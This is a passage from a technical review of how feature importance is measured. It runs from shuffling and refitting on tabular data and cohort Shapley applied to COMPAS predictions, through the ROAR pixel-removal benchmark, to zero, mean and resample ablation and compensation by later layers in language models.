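Another remedy keeps the same shuffle but improves the model. Equally accurate models often give conflicting scores, so an analyst can either average the scores of several models or average their predictions and score the combined model. In the 0.95 example, suppose half the models use only $X_1$ and half use only $X_2$. Their scores for the useless $X_2$ are 0 and 1.9, which average 0.95. The combined model is an even mixture of the two and gives $X_2$ a score of 0.475, so averaging the predictions first halves the false importance but doesn't remove it.

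Paillard and colleagues compared the two strategies on data simulated from three equations, with 20 features and 512 rows, and repeated the comparison 100 times. Combining the models substantially improved their accuracy and clearly improved the accuracy of importance scores from refitting. The gain in score accuracy was barely visible for permutation importance and negligible for conditional shuffling. They explain that shuffling methods use the same model before and after shuffling, so most of its error cancels, whereas refitting compares two models with separate errors.

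For ordinary shuffling, that explanation requires real cases to cover the whole input space. Conditional shuffling doesn't have this requirement, because it keeps rows where real cases are. The features in the three simulations were either independent or correlated at only 0.3, so the experiments barely tested strongly correlated features, where models disagree most on shuffled rows. Averaging may still help with such features, as the example above suggests.

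### Cohort Shapley

Shapley values divide the credit for a prediction among the features, and computing them involves the same choice between ordinary and conditional replacement. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that the conditional version accounts for dependence between features but requires estimates of conditional distributions for arbitrary sets of features. A model with 13 features has 8,192 possible sets.

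Mase and colleagues' method, cohort Shapley, avoids both hypothetical inputs and estimated distributions. To explain one case, the analyst starts with the average prediction for all cases, then narrows the group to cases similar to the target on one feature after another. Each feature's credit is the change in the group's average prediction when the analyst narrows the group on that feature, averaged over all possible orders of the features.

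Their worked example has three yes/no features and the rule $f = x_1 - 2x_2$. If all eight combinations are equally common, the average prediction is −0.5. The target case, (0, 0, 0), has a prediction of 0. Narrowing the group to cases with $x_1 = 0$ lowers the average to −1. Adding $x_2 = 0$ raises it to 0, and adding $x_3 = 0$ changes nothing. Other orders give the same changes, so the credits are −0.5, 1 and 0. They add up to 0.5, the difference between the target's prediction and the overall average. If the combination (1, 1, 0) never occurs, the features become dependent and $x_3$ gets a credit of 0.03, although the rule doesn't use it.

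Janzing and colleagues regard credit for an unused feature as an error, but Mase and colleagues want to be able to give such credit when studying fairness. They applied cohort Shapley to 5,278 Black and White defendants in Florida. COMPAS, a commercial program, had predicted these defendants' risk of reoffending without using race. Mase and colleagues did not have the program, but cohort Shapley requires only its predictions. Learning that a defendant was Black lowered the average difference between actual and predicted reoffending by 3.6 percentage points, and learning that a defendant was White raised it by 5.4 points. By this measure, Black defendants reoffended less than predicted and White defendants more. Shuffling a race column could not have shown this, because the program had no such column.

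The user has to define "similar", which Mase and colleagues accept as a burden. For the COMPAS data, they put ages into three bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. A 44-year-old then counts as similar to a 25-year-old but not to a 46-year-old. Narrower bands would be more faithful, but they would leave few cases in each group, and with many features the group left after matching on all of them may contain only the target. Mase and colleagues also warn that credit can be split between two strongly related features, making both look unimportant, which is the familiar problem with redundant features.

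### Whether importance needs one more model

Hooker and colleagues conclude that variable importance "requires at least one more model". This means either retraining the original model or modeling the feature given the others, and they think it is best to do both. In their example using hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked as an important feature in a random forest under ordinary shuffling, but ranked low when they retrained the forest after the shuffle.

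The claim doesn't apply to audits of a fixed model. TRIP comes closest to avoiding the requirement because it uses the forest's own leaves, but the analyst must add the random column before training and choose a distance.

Mase and colleagues object that a second black box makes an explanation harder to trust. A court deciding whether a program treated a defendant unfairly can debate three age bands, but not the inner workings of a neural network that generates plausible defendants. Researchers who favour modelling the features reply that the relations among features are usually easier to learn than their relation to the outcome. An analyst can also learn them from cases with no recorded outcome. Paillard and colleagues found that errors in the extra model were not the main source of error in their conditional scores, though their features were at most weakly correlated. The 75-fold disagreement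 over the Boston lots shows that the extra model can matter a great deal when features depend on each other strongly and irregularly.

An error in the extra model matters more when the conditional score is high than when it is low. A high score shows that a feature adds information only if the replacement values are realistic, as the scores of 0.066 and 0.019 for the useless $X_2$ illustrate. A low score is safer evidence that the model's accuracy doesn't depend on having the feature. If the replacement values come only from the other features and chance, feeding them to the old model gives a working predictor that doesn't need the feature, even if the values are unrealistic. Knockoffs generally don't meet this condition because the algorithm uses the feature itself to make its copy, but grouping and residual shuffling do. The share of large lots in the Boston housing data is badly described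 by a Gaussian copula, but its residual-based score of 0.72 still suggests that, up to sampling error, someone could predict house prices without that column and add no more than about 0.72 to the regression's squared error of 7.3.

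## Neural network experiments: removing inputs and internal components

The evidence so far comes from tabular data. Researchers run similar tests on neural networks by replacing pixels in an image or overwriting activations, the numbers that one part of a network passes to the next. These tests raise the same doubt about what a fall in accuracy means.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy retraining recovers. (Giles Hooker, who co-wrote the simulation studies above, is a different researcher.) They used this procedure, called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), to test attribution methods, which score how much each pixel contributed to a network's answer.

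1. Train ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on a set of labelled photographs such as ImageNet.
2. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
3. Replace the top-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90% of the image, with the average value of each colour channel.
4. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered training images, and test them on the altered test images.

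As a control, they also replaced pixels chosen at random. On ImageNet they compared retrained networks with one that they had not retrained.

| Test images | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Trained on original images | 76.68% |
| 90% of pixels replaced at random | Trained on original images | 0.5% |
| 90% of pixels replaced at random | Retrained on altered images | 63.53% |

The original network lost 76 points, and retraining recovered 63 of them, leaving a loss of 13. Using the full 76-point drop to measure the information in the missing pixels would overstate that information almost sixfold.

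Unfamiliar images don't account for all of the 63 points. The original network also used many of the missing pixels, and the new networks learned to use other pixels instead. Retraining removes both causes of the drop at once, so we can't tell how large each one was. Replacing 90% of an image is also far more drastic than shuffling one column.

The same paper includes a small test in which the informative features are known. Only 4 of the 16 features contain a small amount of the quantity that determines the label, and all 16 share a much larger source of noise. When the researchers removed the uninformative features first, the original linear model's accuracy fell quickly, while a retrained model lost no accuracy until the informative features began to be removed. The original model's accuracy fell early because least squares had given the uninformative features sizeable weights, which let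 the model subtract the shared noise from the informative ones. The researchers treat this early fall as an error caused by testing without retraining, but it correctly shows that the fitted model uses those features, even though they contain no information about the label by themselves.

Without retraining, three common attribution methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) seemed to work, since replacing their top-ranked pixels greatly reduced the network's accuracy. After retraining, replacing those pixels reduced accuracy less than replacing random ones, at every percentage of pixels replaced and on all three image datasets. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine estimates from 15 noisy copies of each image, did far better than random selection.

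Later work casts doubt on that ranking. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, often improved a method's ROAR score by processing its output in ways that could add no information about the network. They traced this to a bias towards blurry selections of pixels. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, reproduced the worse-than-random result and found a cause. Some pixels are useful evidence for the correct class but stronger evidence for another, so they get negative scores. Removing the top-ranked pixels leaves these in place, and the retrained network learns to rely on them. When Cai and colleagues kept the top-ranked pixels and removed the rest, Integrated Gradients consistently beat the other methods they tried on three small datasets, but it did no better than random on SwinT, a larger network of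 a different design.

None of this affects the contrast between 0.5% and 63.53%, which did not involve an attribution method.

Cai and colleagues also explain that retraining changes what the test measures. An attribution method gets a good ROAR score only if it finds every pixel relevant to the task, including pixels the original network never learned to use. As with refitting on tabular data, the result describes what a new model can learn from the remaining data. As a compromise, they freeze the network except for its final layer and adjust that layer to the altered images. The network can then adapt to the replaced pixels while most of its original processing stays the same.

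If the network stays entirely fixed, the result depends heavily on what replaces the removed inputs. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 75 small square patches in each photograph and found that ResNet-50 often switched to unrelated answers such as "crossword" and "jigsaw puzzle". A vision transformer, which can leave patches out of its input, kept its answer or gave another reasonable one. But using a transformer helps little if the analyst fills the patches instead of leaving them out. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compares nine filler values and concludes that, for both a transformer and a ResNet, deletion scores depend too much on the choice of filler to be reliable.

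### Overwriting activations

Most experiments on internal components use language models, which predict the next word of a text. A typical model is a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and an MLP, which processes the numbers for each word separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, which the model then converts into a score, called a logit, for each possible next word.

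To ablate a component, a researcher overwrites its activation while the model runs and measures how much worse the model does.

| Method | New value | Equivalent for a column of data | How the result can be abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Filling the column with zeros | The component may never output anything near zero |
| Mean ablation | Its average over many inputs | Filling the column with its average | The average may fall between the values that really occur |
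| Resample ablation | Its activation on another, randomly chosen input | Shuffling the column | The value is real but may clash with the other activations |

Resample ablation is the closest to permutation importance and has the same geometrical problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate it with two activations whose natural values fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the horizontal coordinate of a point at the right-hand edge with the vertical coordinate of a point at the top gives a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc. They prove that enough swaps of this kind will leave a region of any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes. They also found that, in three common types of intervention on real networks, the altered activations differed from natural ones by more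 than natural samples differ from each other. They point out that this is harmless if the difference does not affect the later layers.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. Whether this matters in practice depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 between the effects of zero and mean ablation in five model families whose average activations are close to zero. In GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541. Much of the research on individual components uses GPT-2, so its results may depend more on the choice between zero and mean ablation than results for other models would.

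Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, tried to separate the information an ablation deletes from the false information it inserts, which they call "spoofing". They overwrite the activation with whichever constant does the least damage. A constant carries no information about the current input, so if another method that also deletes all of this information does more damage, the excess must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling.

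The other 82% of the resampling damage should not be attributed to abnormal activations alone. Spoofing also occurs when a replacement value is ordinary but wrong for the current sentence. Random replacement adds variance even when no row is unusual, which is where the factor of 2 in the linear-model formula comes from. The best constant may itself be a value that the component never produces, since Li and Janson choose it only for its effect on the loss.

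Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, used a more direct control. Mean ablation of a block changes the running total by some list of numbers. For comparison, they left the block's real output in place and added the same numbers in scrambled order, which makes a disturbance of exactly the same size. If the damage comes from losing the block's information, mean ablation should do more damage than the scrambled version.

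In the smallest of three MambaVision image classifiers, mean ablation of one block lowered accuracy by an average of 0.34 points. A control disturbance of the same size at the same place had nearly the same effect, with an average difference between −0.044 and 0.016 points. Nearly all the damage was therefore what any disturbance of that size would have done there. In two other networks, mean ablation lowered accuracy more than the control did, by up to 4.2 points in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 point in Swin-T.

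Some large drops pass this kind of check easily. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing five selected attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on school mathematics problems by about 41%, and replacing them with averages lowered it by 36%. Zeroing five random heads lowered it by about 6%. Random heads are not matched for the size of the disturbance, but such a large gap is hard to explain unless the model depends on something those five heads provide.

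Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied interventions meant to switch a model's answer to a particular alternative, such as from "he" to "she". An intervention can succeed for the wrong reason if it triggers a pathway that normal text never activates. To detect this, they looked for abnormal activity in the later layers. They planted such pathways in four language models, so that they knew which successes depended on them, and ran about 1.4 million interventions. The distance between an altered activation and natural ones was a poor guide to whether a success depended on a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying the successes that did.

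In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons working outside their normal range, which suggests that the problem is rare. But when tested on planted pathways, the same check caught 80% to 94% of successes where neurons were pushed out of range, and at most 2.6% where each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. Shuffling produces this second kind of abnormality, because it puts ordinary values into impossible combinations.

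### Compensation by later layers

Small effects can also mislead. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter language model in two ways: by its direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred next word, and by how far that logit fell after resample ablation of the layer. Over 1,209 factual prompts, ablation usually lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct contribution. They had expected it to lower the logit by at least that much, since ablation might also disrupt later layers.

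The later layers were compensating for part of the ablated layer's contribution. In one example, after the researchers ablated the attention heads of layer 18, those of layer 20 contributed more. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the preferred word, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that contributed 1 logit would appear to contribute only 0.3. McGrath and colleagues warned that a weak ablation effect does not show that a component is unimportant. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) later found the same behaviour for single attention heads in models of several families and sizes, though it was noisy and sometimes overcorrected.

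How much a model compensates can depend on its size. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) studied the heads that retrieve the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. The researchers measured the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names, and ablated enough heads in each model to remove 0.5 logits of direct contribution to that gap.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
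|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Made up by the rest of the model | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Net fall in the gap | −0.05 | 0.38 |

The smaller model, with 410 million parameters, did slightly better without heads that had been helping it. An analyst who looked only at the model's output would conclude that the heads were useless or mildly harmful. In the model with 12 billion parameters, the effect of removing the heads was much closer to their direct contribution. The trend may not extend to other tasks, and even the larger model is small by current standards.

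Compensation can also occur when components are only partly damaged. Rounding the weights of ten such heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit numbers, using a deliberately crude method, reduced their direct contribution by 1.70 logits but the gap by only 0.54.

How misleading a small effect is depends on how the compensation works. McGrath and colleagues describe two extreme cases in which ablation has no effect. In one, a later component always cancels what an earlier one adds, so the earlier one's contribution never reaches the output. In the other, a backup does nothing until the main component fails and then takes over completely. The lack of effect is misleading in the backup case, because the intact model's answer came entirely from the main component.

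Recent evidence suggests that cancellation accounts for much of the apparent compensation after ablation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) gradually varied the strength of a signal, instead of deleting it, in four language models judging whether statements were true or false. A backup that switches on should stay flat until the signal is weak enough and then rise, whereas a response that is always present should change in proportion to the signal. Of 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 responded roughly in proportion, and 52 of these opposed it. The researchers had chosen the units for their connection to words about truth and falsehood, so the share may differ elsewhere. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found opposition between neighbouring layers without ablating anything. In five of seven model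 families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had just added.

When a later unit always cancels a fixed proportion of what a head adds, a small ablation effect correctly measures the head's net contribution but doesn't show how much the head adds before the later unit acts. For example, if the head adds 1 logit and the later unit subtracts 70% of that, the head's net contribution is 0.3 logits, and ablating it lowers the output by 0.3. Ablating the head can raise the output only if the later unit subtracts more than the head adds, in which case the head was not helping overall.

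Compensation therefore makes a small drop weaker evidence that a component is unimportant. When an analyst shuffles one column of a table, the other columns keep their values. When a researcher overwrites an activation, every later component that takes it as input can change its own output, and these changes can offset the effect of the overwriting. The limits derived earlier for small drops still apply to the final predictions, so an accurate network whose loss hardly rises must be giving nearly the same answers as before. However, the component may still play a major part in producing those answers when the network is intact. The other half of the one-way claim, that a large drop may not reflect importance, holds up well in these experiments.

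Removing components together reveals some of what single ablations miss, as it does for redundant features. In MambaVision, removing any one block did little, but removing all the blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Kousar and Zia found that the combined damage from scrambled disturbances to the same blocks exceeded the sum of their individual effects by far less, so here the damage did depend on what the blocks computed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) is about finding backup heads in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone placed a true backup above another head only 60–75% of the time, depending on the replacement value, compared with 50% for guessing. A ranking that accounts for what each head does once others are removed raised this to 94–97%.
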